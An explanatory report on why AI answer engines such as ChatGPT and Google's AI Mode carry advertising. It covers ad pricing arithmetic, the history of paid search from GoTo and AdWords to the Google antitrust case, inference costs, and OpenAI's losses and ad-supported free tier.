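# Why AI-generated search answers come to carry advertising, and how the need for revenue changes them

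## Answer engines and how search advertising is sold

An answer engine is an online service that replies to a question with text written by a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots. Instead of the ranked list of links that an ordinary search engine returns, it gives a few sentences or paragraphs, usually drawn from web pages it has just looked up, and many users read no further. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, call these services "generative engines" and point out that each reply takes substantial computing to produce, while a page of links takes comparatively little.

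Someone might ask an answer engine which dehumidifier to buy for a damp cellar of twenty square metres. The service turns the question into one or more search queries and runs them against an index of the web. It then gives the language model the question and passages from the pages it found. The model writes a reply from that material, perhaps a few sentences on tank size and noise that suggest two or three machines, and the service may attach links to the pages it used. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The user can usually ask a follow-up question, such as "which of those is quietest?", and the model takes the earlier exchange into account. A chatbot can also answer without searching, using what it learned in training, and then there may be no sources to cite.

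Six products matter most here. AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google places at the top of some ordinary search results pages. AI Mode is Google's separate conversational search, in which AI writes the whole reply and the user can ask follow-up questions. Google's chief executive said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026) that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by July 2026. ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot, which searches the web when a question seems to need it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts its weekly users at more than 1.2 billion. Gemini is Google's general-purpose assistant, an app separate from Search. *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice* (Southern, 2026) reports that it reached a billion monthly users in August. Copilot is Microsoft's assistant, built into its Bing search engine and Windows software. Perplexity,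 from a start-up of the same name, has presented itself from the beginning as a search tool and puts numbered citations in its replies.

### The terms of the trade

Content on these screens is either organic or sponsored. An organic result is a link, mention or answer that the system selected as useful, without payment, while a sponsored result appears because an advertiser paid for it. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the companies' official documentation in May 2026 and found that the main products carrying ads all described placing them in a labelled unit, visually separate from the AI-written reply. They did not set out to audit the companies' descriptions. In-answer advertising instead places sponsored content in the text of the reply. OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that advertising does not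 influence what ChatGPT's answers say.

In the cellar example, suppose an ad for a dehumidifier appears under the reply. Each time the ad is shown to a user is an impression, and each tap on it is a click. The click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click, so an ad with 1,000 impressions and eight clicks has a rate of 0.8%. If the user buys the dehumidifier, the advertiser has a conversion, which is whatever action the ad was meant to produce, such as a sale, a sign-up or a phone call.

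Advertisers can pay at different points along that path. Under CPM (cost per mille), they pay per thousand impressions whether or not anyone reacts, so they carry the risk of a dull ad. Under CPC (cost per click), they pay only when someone clicks, which shifts that risk to the platform because it may earn nothing for the screen space. ChatGPT accepts both kinds of bid in an auction that ranks ads by bid and relevance together. By August 2026, most of its campaigns used CPC or bidding aimed at conversions, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

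Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports its advertising business in these same terms. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) gives figures from the company's quarterly filing to US regulators. Between July and September 2026, paid clicks on Google's own properties rose 8% from a year earlier, and the average price of a click rose 4%. Together these amount to growth of about 12%, which matches the growth in Google's search revenue, although the click count also includes ads in Gmail, Maps and the Play store. For the partner websites where Google places ads for others, Alphabet reports impressions instead of clicks. Impressions fell 14% while the price of each rose 14%, so the two changes nearly cancelled out.

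Ad load is the number of ads a platform shows per query or per answer. The monetisation rate is the advertising revenue the platform earns per query, often given per thousand queries.

### What a thousand answers earn

The monetisation rate of an answer engine comes from three numbers:

revenue per thousand answers = share of answers that carry an ad × ads per answer that carries any × CPM

If a service puts one ad on 20% of its answers at a CPM of $25, a thousand answers produce 200 impressions. At $25 per thousand impressions, those 200 earn $5, or half a cent per answer averaged over all 1,000.

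The inputs are plausible. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, describes one ad unit below a response. The $25 is within the $15 to $40 range that The Keyword reported for ChatGPT in spring 2026, down from a launch price of $60. The 20% is just a round number. At half a cent an answer, a business that wants $1 billion a year from advertising has to produce 200 billion answers a year, or about 550 million a day.

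Doubling any one of the three numbers doubles the $5. They are not equally easy to double, and changing one can affect the others. A company can choose to raise its ad load overnight, but people who see more ads may click on a smaller share of them. The CPM depends on what advertisers will bid.

When advertisers pay by the click, the sum needs one more step, which turns clicks back into the price of a thousand impressions:

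revenue per thousand impressions = click-through rate × CPC × 1,000

A click-through rate of 1% and a CPC of $2.50 give 0.01 × $2.50 × 1,000, or $25 per thousand impressions, and so the same $5 per thousand answers as before. Real figures for ChatGPT vary widely. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ad CTR Topped 1% In 4 Markets, Not In The U.S*, reported panel data in which users clicked on more than 1% of ads in four countries, but less than that in the United States. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, found that one advertiser's account paid $1.72 a click. At that price and a 1% click-through rate, a thousand impressions earn $17.20, or $3.44 per thousand answers if a fifth of answers carry ads. Other advertisers paid from $3 to $22 a click, according to Osmundson (2026), in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads*.

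In the end, the revenue from a visit limits what advertisers will pay for a click. According to the title of Rijo's article on ChatGPT, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brings a shop $0.89, compared with $2.45 from a Google search ad. A shop that paid $1.72 for an $0.89 visit would get back about half its money. Rijo calculates that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to match the return on Google. At that price, with ads on a fifth of answers and a 1% click-through rate, a thousand answers would earn 52 cents, roughly a tenth of the worked example. These are averages over online shops, and a seller of insurance or business software can afford to pay far more for a customer. Some advertisers will also pay just to have people see their name. Still, a price well above what visits bring in is hard to sustain once the first experimental budgets run out.

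### Why a query is worth money

Most advertising relies on guesses about who might want a product. A television channel sells its audience by age and region, and a social network infers interests from what people have looked at before. Someone who searches for dehumidifiers removes the need to guess, because they have a damp cellar and are thinking of spending money on it now. A manufacturer who reaches them at that moment is competing for a sale that somebody will probably make anyway. This readiness to buy is called commercial intent, and it explains why a few words in a search box can be worth more to an advertiser than a great deal of data about the person who typed them.

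It also explains why most queries are worth nothing to advertisers. A seller has very little to advertise beside a question about the causes of the First World War or a request to tidy up an email. According to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*, an OpenAI executive said that 20% of weekly users show commercial intent. But that figure counts people, and someone who asks one shopping question in a week may ask fifty others, so the share of answers that suit advertising is probably much smaller.

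Conversation should give advertisers a richer signal than keywords do. Kanchwala's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reports, citing Pichai's remarks in October 2026, that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional ones. OpenAI tells advertisers that people who come to ChatGPT explain what they want, what matters to them and what limits they face. Someone who has described the cellar, the budget and the sleeping baby upstairs has revealed more than any keyword could. Rijo's figures don't fit this pitch well, since for now the richer conversations lead to poorer visits. Perhaps many people use a chatbot to think a purchase over and then buy elsewhere later, so the ad has an effect that counts of clicks and sales miss. Or perhaps the matching of ads to conversations is still crude. Either explanation is consistent with the figures.

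### Revenue now against users later

Zhang and colleagues build their model of the business on the fact that an answer costs money to produce whether or not it carries an ad. If producing one answer costs κ, an answer without an ad earns the company −κ. An answer with an ad earns P × R − κ, where P is the probability that the user engages with the reply and R is the ad revenue if they do. On any single answer, including an ad is therefore more profitable whenever its expected revenue, P × R, is above zero.

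The need to keep users coming back limits how many ads a company shows. In Zhang and colleagues' model, each ad a user sees lowers the chance that they stay, while good experience without ads builds towards a paid subscription. The best policy is therefore to show an ad only when its immediate payoff is greater than the long-run value of leaving it out. This means more ads when queries are lucrative or users are tolerant, and fewer when users can easily switch to a rival. In simulations, heavy advertising brought in more at first but then shrank the user base, and a later switch to ad-free answers did not fully make up the loss. Zhang and colleagues assume that ads drive people away and do not measure it, so their model can show the direction of each effect but not the number of ads at which a real service would start to lose people.

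### Where things stand

As of early December 2026, Google sells ads around and inside AI Overviews and in AI Mode, although AI Mode still earns less than ordinary search (Abu-Fadel 2026, *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*). ChatGPT shows ads in 89 countries to users of its free and cheapest plans, and its advertising revenue passed an annualized rate of $1 billion in August. The Gemini app seems likely to carry ads too, as a Google DeepMind job listing sought an engineering director to bring ads into it (Dergarabedian 2026, *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*). Among the large companies, Anthropic, by contrast, has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads.

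Most answer engines began without advertising, and some of the people who built them were openly wary of it. Why do free answers attract advertising so reliably, and what happens to the answers once they carry it?

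## How web search went from a free service to an advertising business

Web search companies faced the same problem in the 1990s, when they had to pay for computers and staff but people didn't expect to pay for searches. The best-known engines, including Yahoo, Excite and AltaVista, sold banner ads, the rectangular pictures still found at the top of many web pages. Advertisers paid for every thousand times a banner was shown, so a company earned more when its visitors looked at more pages. Good search reduced that income, because a visitor who found the right link straight away left after one page. Many of these companies added news, email and horoscopes to keep people on the site.

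### GoTo.com and the sale of results

In February 1998 Idealab, a Californian firm that started internet businesses, launched GoTo.com, a search engine where websites could buy their place in the results through real-time bidding, as InternetNews (1998) reported. Entrepreneur's *Pay To Play* gave the example that if Ford outbid Chevrolet for searches about automobiles, Ford's site would go to the top. The page showed the price each site had paid. GoTo listed the sites its editors liked best below the paying sites, and the other non-paying sites last.

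GoTo charged advertisers for each click, while banner sellers charged for each time an ad was shown. Its advertisers paid between one cent and a dollar a click, according to InternetNews' *GoTo.com Claims More than 1,000 Advertisers*, and the company mocked banners as "really just billboards for the Internet". A shop could buy visits from people who had just searched for what it sold, and could work out within days whether those visits brought in more than they cost.

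Bill Gross, Idealab's founder, thought the scheme would also improve the results. Spammers had learned to trick older engines into ranking their pages first by filling them with repeated keywords. Gross reasoned that charging for listings would keep spammers out because they would not pay, according to The History of the Web's *GoTo*. When he presented GoTo at the TED conference, many people found the idea corrupt. He answered that the Yellow Pages worked the same way and nobody minded, according to class notes from Duke University. The comparison holds for someone who wants a plumber, since most plumbers who pay for a large ad can fix a tap. It is much weaker for someone who wants to know what a rash might be, and people used search engines for both kinds of question.

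The industry adopted paid listings anyway because they made money. Cohen wrote in *Search Engines*, an article for Time magazine, that the older engines had a certain purity but no stream of profit, and that Gross had found one. GoTo began to supply its paid listings to other companies' search pages, and this soon earned more than its own site did. The company renamed itself Overture in 2001, worked with MSN and Yahoo, and two years later sold itself to Yahoo for $1.63 billion, according to The Register (2012). By then it had given up its own search site because its managers feared losing the big customers that the site competed with.

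### The warning in Brin and Page's appendix

Sergey Brin and Larry Page built the first version of Google as doctoral students at Stanford. It indexed at least 24 million pages and ranked them largely by the links between them. They described the system in a 1998 paper, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix, "Advertising and Mixed Motives", they argued against the way other search engines made money.

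Brin and Page's main example was a search for "cellular phone". Google put a study of how phone calls distract drivers at the top because many important pages linked to it. They doubted that a search engine selling phone ads could justify that result to its advertisers. They expected engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They thought small biases were the most dangerous, because an engine could move friendly companies up slightly and rivals down slightly without anybody noticing.

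In another example, which involved no favouritism, a major search engine failed to return an airline's home page when people searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive ad on that search, which it would not have needed if the engine had worked better. Brin and Page concluded that the better a search engine is, the fewer ads its users need. They conceded that companies would always have some reason to advertise, such as to win customers from competitors or to sell something new. But they still wanted a competitive search engine that was open to inspection and belonged to the academic world.

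The airline example is still more relevant than the one about phones. A company can keep a promise that payments won't affect its rankings and still earn less whenever a free result answers the question well enough. Without breaking that promise, it can protect its revenue by delaying some improvements or placing ads where people will see them before the free result.

### AdWords and the ranking of ads by clicks

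Google took up advertising regardless, and launched AdWords in October 2000. Advertisers wrote short text ads, chose the search words that would trigger them and paid each time an ad was shown. Google put the ads in a separate column on the results page, according to Techdirt's *Error 402*. This addressed people's objection to GoTo, because advertisers could buy a place beside the results but not among them.

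In February 2002 Google began charging advertisers by the click, as Overture did, and ranking ads by a combination of bid and click-through rate. Overture sued, claiming that Google's system infringed its patent. In 2004 Yahoo, which by then owned Overture, settled the suit for 2.7 million Google shares.

The use of click-through rates was Google's real improvement. A company that charges by the click wants to know how much a showing of the ad will earn on average, which is the bid multiplied by the chance of a click. Suppose three sellers of dehumidifiers compete for a single space, and each pays its full bid:

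| Seller | Bid per click | Click-through rate | Clicks per 1,000 impressions | Revenue per 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 0.5% | 5 | $10 |
| B | $1.20 | 1.5% | 15 | $18 |
| C | $0.80 | 3.0% | 30 | $24 |

Seller A wins under GoTo's rule, but seller C wins under Google's. Google then earns $24 instead of $10, and six times as many people click the ad. Seller A could still win the space by bidding more than $4.80 a click. An advertiser therefore has a reason to write an honest, specific ad and to avoid searches where it has nothing to offer, because each time people ignore its ad, its next placement becomes more expensive.

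Ranking ads by clicks raised relevance and revenue together, which largely explains why people put up with ads on Google. But a click shows only that an ad attracted somebody, and a seller can attract people by exaggerating. The ranking also compares only sellers who pay, so if the best dehumidifier comes from a firm that buys no ads, it won't appear in the ad column.

### More ads and fainter labels

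For its first decade or so, Google kept most ads at the side of the page, with a few above the results on a tinted background. Phones had no room for a side column, so the ads went above the results and pushed them down. In February 2016, Google removed the side column on desktop computers and began showing up to four ads above the results on searches with strong commercial intent.

Google kept marking its ads over the same years, but the marking became less noticeable, although US regulators had asked search companies in 2002 to make paid results clear. In 2013 Google replaced the tinted background behind ads with a small yellow label. It turned the label green in 2016, the same colour as the web addresses next to it, and reduced it to a thin green outline in 2017. In May 2019 a new phone layout marked ads with the word "Ad" in black, where ordinary results showed the site's icon. When Google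 brought that layout to desktop in January 2020, so many users complained that ads and results looked alike that it withdrew the icons within weeks.

Google also cut its ad load at one point. In 2015, three Google researchers, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, published a study of how people learn to ignore ads when many of the ads are poor. An ordinary experiment lasting a week or two misses this because the habit takes months to form. Measuring it let the researchers estimate the long-run cost of a crowded page, and Google halved the ad load on mobile searches. It expected people to click more on the remaining ads, so that revenue would not suffer in the end. Google had measured in practice the same trade-off that Zhang and colleagues put into their model of answer engines. Even after that cut, a Google executive complained to colleagues in February 2019 about two and a half screens of ads on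 a phone.

### Raising the price of a click

A search company with no room for more ads can still charge more for each one. The best evidence on this comes from United States v. Google, an antitrust case filed in 2020. On 5 August 2024 the U.S. District Court (2024) ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads beside search results. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had done so chiefly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default search engine. Google handled nearly 90% of US searches in 2020.

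The ruling describes at length the auction adjustments that Google's staff called pricing knobs. Google's auction charges the winner only enough to beat the runner-up, so raising the runner-up's score makes the winner pay more. In the example above, seller C needs to match the $18 that seller B would bring in, so it pays 60 cents a click. If Google treats B's click-through rate as 1.8% instead of 1.5%, C has to match $21.60 and pays 72 cents, a fifth more, although nobody has changed a bid. One of the knobs, known as squashing, worked in roughly this way. Another occasionally swapped the top two ads when their scores were close, which gave the leader a reason to bid higher to keep the top position.

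Judge Mehta found that Google raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for normal auction fluctuations, and that it did so without considering what rivals charged. Prabhakar Raghavan, then Google's head of advertising, had noticed this omission in January 2019, when he asked a colleague why a discussion of pricing considered only Google and the advertiser, even though advertisers could also take their money to a competitor (Raghavan, 2019).

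The closing slides of the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) collect the most damaging testimony and quote Google executives on raising prices by 5%. The government chose these lines to win its case and left out whatever Google's witnesses said in the company's defense. In one revealing exchange, Adam Juda, a vice-president for product management, preferred to speak of finding fairer prices, "where those new prices are higher than the previous ones".

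Google argued that the prices reflected better ads. This is partly convincing, because a shop will pay more for a click that is more likely to end in a sale. But the winner in the squashing example pays more for exactly the same clicks. In its September 2025 remedies decision, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), the U.S. District Court let Google keep its Chrome browser but ordered it to disclose material changes to its ad auctions.

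### The 2019 dispute over query growth

Search revenue depends on the number of searches as well as the price of ads, and in early 2019 the number of searches was disappointing. The trial exhibits include the emails that Google's search and advertising executives exchanged about it.

On 1 February, Google's finance department asked the search team for about three million more daily users in the United States and Germany, on top of a worldwide goal of 1.85 billion. Shashi Thakur, an engineering executive in search, refused. In the email thread *Re: Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, 2019), he wrote that the ads team could deliver a revenue figure by adjusting a model, but search had no similar way to increase its number of users. He added that Google's founders had separated search from ads for good reason.

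Nick Fox, a search executive who had once worked on ads, explained the ads team's complaint by comparing Google to a factory. The ads team set the price of the widgets, the search team controlled how many the factory made, and the ads team felt that it was the only one trying. Fox still thought the search team's approach was right. He wrote that the ads team's methods produced two and a half screens of ads on mobile queries, "But also strong revenue growth". In October 2024 he took charge of the division that runs both search and ads.

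Thakur compared search to a shopping mall. The search team wanted people to visit often and to make each visit efficient. On an efficient visit, people looked at fewer products, which for Google meant fewer queries and fewer clicks on ads. He expected this to pay off over the years, but not in the quarter that the finance department cared about.

Four days after the finance request, the ads team declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem that takes priority over ordinary work. In *search revenue code yellow* (Fisher and Dischler, 2019), Jerry Dischler, a senior ads executive, listed three causes of weak revenue: query growth was far behind forecast, especially on desktop computers; new ad features were arriving later than the year before; and spending was weak among certain advertisers, such as US financial firms and car companies. Darin Fisher, of the Chrome team, forwarded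 the message to Ben Gomes, who ran search. Gomes wrote to Fox the next morning that they were "getting too close to the money". He said he would help find out why queries had fallen but would not help make up the lost revenue.

The code yellow lasted seven weeks, according to Gizmodo. Towards its end, in an email that the exhibit list in U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2023) dates to 23 March, Gomes wrote that he distrusted the number of queries as a target because Google could raise it quickly by making search worse, for instance by turning off spelling correction so that people had to search again. He testified in 2023 that he did not think Google would really do so. A slide in Google's *2019 Commercial OKR* (2019), a presentation on company goals from that April, nonetheless listed the danger that query growth was easy to produce in the short term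 by means that were bad for users. It also called for "church/state separation" between ads and search ranking.

The pressure returned within days. Seven months earlier, the Chrome team had changed the browser's address bar in a way that reduced the number of searches. In *Re: Important SQV Update*, a thread about search query volume, Dischler (2019) asked whether Chrome should reverse the change. Everyone in the thread agreed that a reversal would be worse for users, and some people in a test group had already reported the old version as a bug. Anil Sabharwal, who ran Chrome, offered other changes to bring searches back, but on 3 May Dischler replied that these would not be enough. He wrote that the sales staff were about to miss their quota for a second quarter, that investors would drive down the share price, and that a new mobile layout due by the end of May would be "very revenue positive"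 but could not close the gap alone. He asked for quick adjustments, including "other ranking tweaks".

This probably referred to the order of suggestions in Chrome's address bar, though Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, took it as pressure from the ads team to change Google's organic rankings. Dischler was writing to the head of Chrome, and a few days earlier Sabharwal had used "search ranking" for the order of those suggestions, where his team planned to nudge searches towards the top. Even so, an ads executive was asking product teams to change what users saw so that the company could meet its quarterly target. The emails do not show that he got Google to reorder its search results.

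Ed Zitron, a technology writer, made a larger claim, that Google rolled back the quality of its search in March 2019 to produce more queries. Google called this "baseless speculation", an answer Zitron quotes and disputes in *In Response To Google*. His evidence is mostly about timing. Google also denied at the trial that ads affect organic results, according to The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023). The exhibits are consistent with that denial. They show that slower growth put steady pressure on people who had once been free to ignore revenue, and that these people resisted some of it. In June 2020 Raghavan, the head of ads, replaced Gomes as head of search.

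### What search ads were good for

But advertising has also kept web search free, so a student with no money has had the same search engine as a banker for more than twenty years. Subscriptions, the obvious alternative, have had little success. Sridhar Ramaswamy, who ran Google's advertising until 2018, left to found Neeva, an ad-free search engine funded by subscriptions. It closed to the public in 2023.

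The ads often helped. Someone who needs a locksmith at midnight is glad to see ads for locksmiths, and a new company has no other quick way to appear on a page that favours sites with years of links behind them. Brin and Page allowed for such cases in their appendix. An experiment at eBay, which the economists Blake, Nosko and Tadelis published in 2015, supports both this point and their point about the airline. In 2012 eBay stopped buying ads on its own name on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, and the free links picked up 99.5% of the clicks it had been paying for, so the ads had brought it almost no extra visits. Ads on ordinary product searches did bring in people who were new to eBay or rarely used it. But regular customers, who accounted for most of the clicks, bought as much without the ads, so eBay lost money on them overall.

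So the value of a search ad depended heavily on whether the searcher already knew where to go. An ad could tell people about a seller they didn't know, but when they searched for a site by name, the site was mostly paying to reach people who were already looking for it.

### How far answer engines can follow

AI answer engines have followed much of the same pattern as web search. People take up a service because it is free, and by the time ads appear they use it out of habit. Google sold its first AdWords ads about two years after its founding, while OpenAI waited more than three years after launching ChatGPT to introduce ads. Ads on the minority of questions with commercial intent then pay for answering the rest. Answer engines have also adopted the auction that ranks ads by bid and relevance, largely unchanged from Google's 2002 version.

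Whether ad load will rise as growth slows is harder to judge, because the history of search is mostly the history of one company. Google raised its ad prices and lengthened its columns of ads in a market where, the court found, it faced little threat from rivals. Answer engines now have strong rivals, and Zhang and colleagues' model suggests that a company should show fewer ads when users can easily leave. But Google was already very profitable in 2019, and a shortfall against forecast still set off a code yellow. A company that loses money on its free users will come under pressure to raise revenue sooner.

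Other parts of the search precedent fit AI answers badly. A search page puts paid and unpaid links side by side, so a phone ad can sit next to a study of distracted drivers and the user can read either. An answer engine writes one reply, and the user often needs nothing more. In Thakur's shopping mall comparison, this is the extreme case of an efficient visit, since a person may learn which dehumidifier to buy without looking at a single shop. By Brin and Page's reasoning, a better answer leaves users with less need for the ad beneath it. Google's slides from April 2019 describe a related difficulty: new kinds of result can draw clicks away from ads in the short term, and new ad formats rarely earn as much as search ads.

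Google could show no ads on most searches and still make large profits from the rest. AI-generated answers cost more to produce than search results, so the answers with ads have to bring in more money to cover those without.

ChatGPT also has less room for ads. Google can stack four above its results and more below them, while ChatGPT has a single unit under the reply. A company in that position can still raise its prices or show more ads, but both have limits, which Google spent twenty years approaching. The reply takes up the most space on the screen. A search company could keep advertisers out of its results by running ads and rankings as separate systems, as Google says it does. In an answer engine, one model writes the whole reply, so if advertisers ever pay for a place in it, no column or box will separate the paid content from the rest.

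## What free answers cost, and why OpenAI turned to advertising

Google can pay for its AI answers out of an advertising business that earns about $265 billion a year, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026). OpenAI had no advertising income, and hundreds of millions of people used its product for free. Subscribers, business customers and investors were paying for those users' answers. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* points out that OpenAI's largest rivals have other businesses to offset the cost of AI. But because OpenAI had no older ad business for the new answers to undercut, any money it made from ads would be extra.

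### The cost of one answer

Most of the cost of an answer is inference, the computing it takes to run a finished model. Dividing OpenAI's inference spending by the number of messages gives a rough cost per answer. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, cite press reports that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users, which leaves around $4 billion for free users. ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, or roughly 900 billion a year, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site for marketers.

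Each free message cost 0.44 cents if free users sent all of those messages, or 0.66 cents if they sent two thirds of them. Half a cent is therefore a fair guess for 2025, though a plain text answer probably cost less, because the same bill covers images.

Price lists give another estimate. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge separately for tokens read and tokens written. Suppose an answer engine reads 5,000 tokens, mostly from web pages it has looked up, and writes a reply of 400. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) sets out three illustrative price levels, which give these costs for the example:

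| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $0.20 | $1.20 | 0.15 cents |
| Middle | $2 | $12 | 1.5 cents |
| Most capable | $5 | $30 | 3.7 cents |

OpenAI lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2 and $10 for business customers, so the same answer would come to 1.4 cents. OpenAI's own cost should be lower, because a list price normally includes some profit. Thrad's *ChatGPT Cost Per Query* gives a range from under a tenth of a cent for a short exchange to tens of cents for a long problem that the model has to reason through. Thrad has a commercial interest in chatbot advertising, but its range is in line with the table.

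A company can save a lot by sending easy questions to a small model. If four questions in five go to the small model in the table and the rest to the most capable, the average answer costs about 0.9 cents, compared with 3.7 cents if the most capable model answers everything. The saving depends on the price gap between the models and on how many questions need the expensive one. OpenAI seems to do something similar. Free accounts get a model called GPT-5.6 Luna by default and a "Think" button for harder questions, according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking computing costs.

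The service in the opening example showed ads on a fifth of its answers and earned half a cent per answer, so it would roughly break even at 2025 costs. At the click price Rijo thought would match the return on Google, it would earn a tenth as much and lose money on nearly every free user.

### Cheaper tokens and a larger bill

The price of a token has fallen quickly. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens read when it began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did the same work at least as well for $0.10, a 600-fold drop, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). That is about a threefold fall each year. The decline sped up from May 2024, as the Chinese company DeepSeek set off a price war and OpenAI then released a cheap small model, GPT-4o-mini. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites a faster fall of about tenfold a year for models of equal ability.

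At either rate, an answer that cost half a cent in 2025 should cost less than a fifth of a cent a year later. Yet OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on inference in 2025 and is on course to spend $14.1 billion in 2026, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

*Photons = Tokens* compares cheaper tokens to James Watt's steam engine, which burned less coal for the same work and so made steam worth using in far more places. If the price of a token falls tenfold and people use twelve times as many, total spending rises by a fifth. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew from 700 million to more than a billion between July 2025 and August 2026. Companies also tend to spend the savings on better models instead of serving old ones more cheaply, and models that reason at length before replying write many more tokens per question.

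Most of the recent growth in OpenAI's inference costs comes from paying customers, who each use far more computing than free users. beyond10x's *The Math Behind Your $20 Subscription of LLM models* (2026), which relies on Sacra's figures, puts the cost of the free tier at about $4.8 billion in 2026, or 34% of inference costs, down from nearly half in 2025.

### OpenAI's accounts

Ed Zitron, who had accused Google of worsening its search to produce more queries, later saw OpenAI's audited accounts. Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published the main figures:

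| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7bn | $13.1bn |
| Cost of revenue | $2.7bn | $7.5bn |
| Research and development | $7.8bn | $19.2bn |
| Sales and marketing | $1.1bn | $5.7bn |
| General and administrative | $0.9bn | $1.6bn |
| Operating loss | $8.8bn | $20.9bn |

The headline loss for 2025 was even larger, at $38.5 billion, but it includes a huge accounting charge from OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, so the operating loss is a better measure of how the business is doing.

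Research and development alone cost more than OpenAI earned. OpenAI spent about $4 billion on answering free users, about an eighth of its total spending, so it would still have lost around $17 billion if it had closed the free tier and kept every paying customer. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* (2026) argues more optimistically from the same accounts that OpenAI's gross margin of 43% means it makes money on what it sells and loses it on building the next model.

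How encouraging that margin is depends on where OpenAI records the cost of serving free users. Sevilla and colleagues, working from press reports, found a margin closer to a third. They suspect that OpenAI counted computing for free users as marketing in early 2025, since the free product is its main way of advertising the paid ones. The fivefold jump in sales and marketing expenses is consistent with this. But only $527 million of the $17.2 billion in expenses that OpenAI owed to Microsoft that year was for sales and marketing, so either other suppliers provided the computing for free users or OpenAI recorded most of its cost under other categories.

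OpenAI's revenue has grown quickly in 2026, but its losses have grown too. It took in $10 billion between July and September, almost 50% more than in the previous quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion from one quarter to the next. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) cites internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion for all of 2026. OpenAI's adjusted operating losses in those two quarters alone exceeded that figure.

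OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more than it brings in between 2026 and 2030, according to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030*. In the same forecast, as reported by 鲍 (2026) in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, revenue would climb from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. Revenue would total about $840 billion over the five years, but computing and infrastructure alone would cost about $856 billion. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026 and could run through that money as early as 2028.

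### The case for a free tier with ads

Few of ChatGPT's users pay for it. In late 2025, a reported 35 million of its 800 million weekly users, or 4.4%, subscribed to its Plus and Pro plans. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), it had about 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users by June 2026, or between 5% and 6%.

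CostBench, a site that compares software prices, listed ChatGPT's monthly plans in November 2026 as $8 for Go, $20 for Plus and $100 for Pro, which had cost $200 in January. Someone who asks ChatGPT a few questions a week may find it useful but not worth the $96 a year that Go costs. OpenAI could cut the price for that person, but then people who would have paid more would also pay less. It partly avoids this by charging less in poorer countries. In India, Go cost ₹399 a month, or about $4.40, when OpenAI announced its ads. Even so, most ChatGPT users pay nothing.

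Spreading $4 billion over the roughly 765 million people who don't pay for Plus or Pro gives a cost of a little over $5 each per year. Advertisers may be willing to pay to reach people who won't pay OpenAI. If ads bring in more than $5 per user a year, the free tier supports itself and OpenAI makes money on each new user instead of losing it.

So far, ads bring in much less per user than subscriptions. OpenAI reached an advertising run rate of $1 billion in August 2026, when it had more than a billion weekly users. That is about $1 a user a year, against $96 from a Go subscriber. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online shopping day at the end of November. The later figure works out to $2.50 a year for each of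 1.2 billion users, but it comes from the busiest shopping week of the year and will probably fall in January.

These averages understate the revenue from each user who sees ads, because many users never see any. OpenAI doesn't show ads to subscribers on its more expensive plans, to people it believes are under 18, or in countries where it has not yet launched them. If ads reached only half of the weekly users in August, each of those users brought in $2 instead of $1. That is still less than half of the $5, which may have changed since 2025.

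OpenAI expected this to take time, projecting ad revenue of $2 per free user in 2026 and up to $15 in 2030, according to Sevilla and colleagues. At $15, the free tier would make a good profit unless the cost of serving each user tripled. Google's history in search suggests that revenue per user can keep rising for many years, though Google dominated its market.

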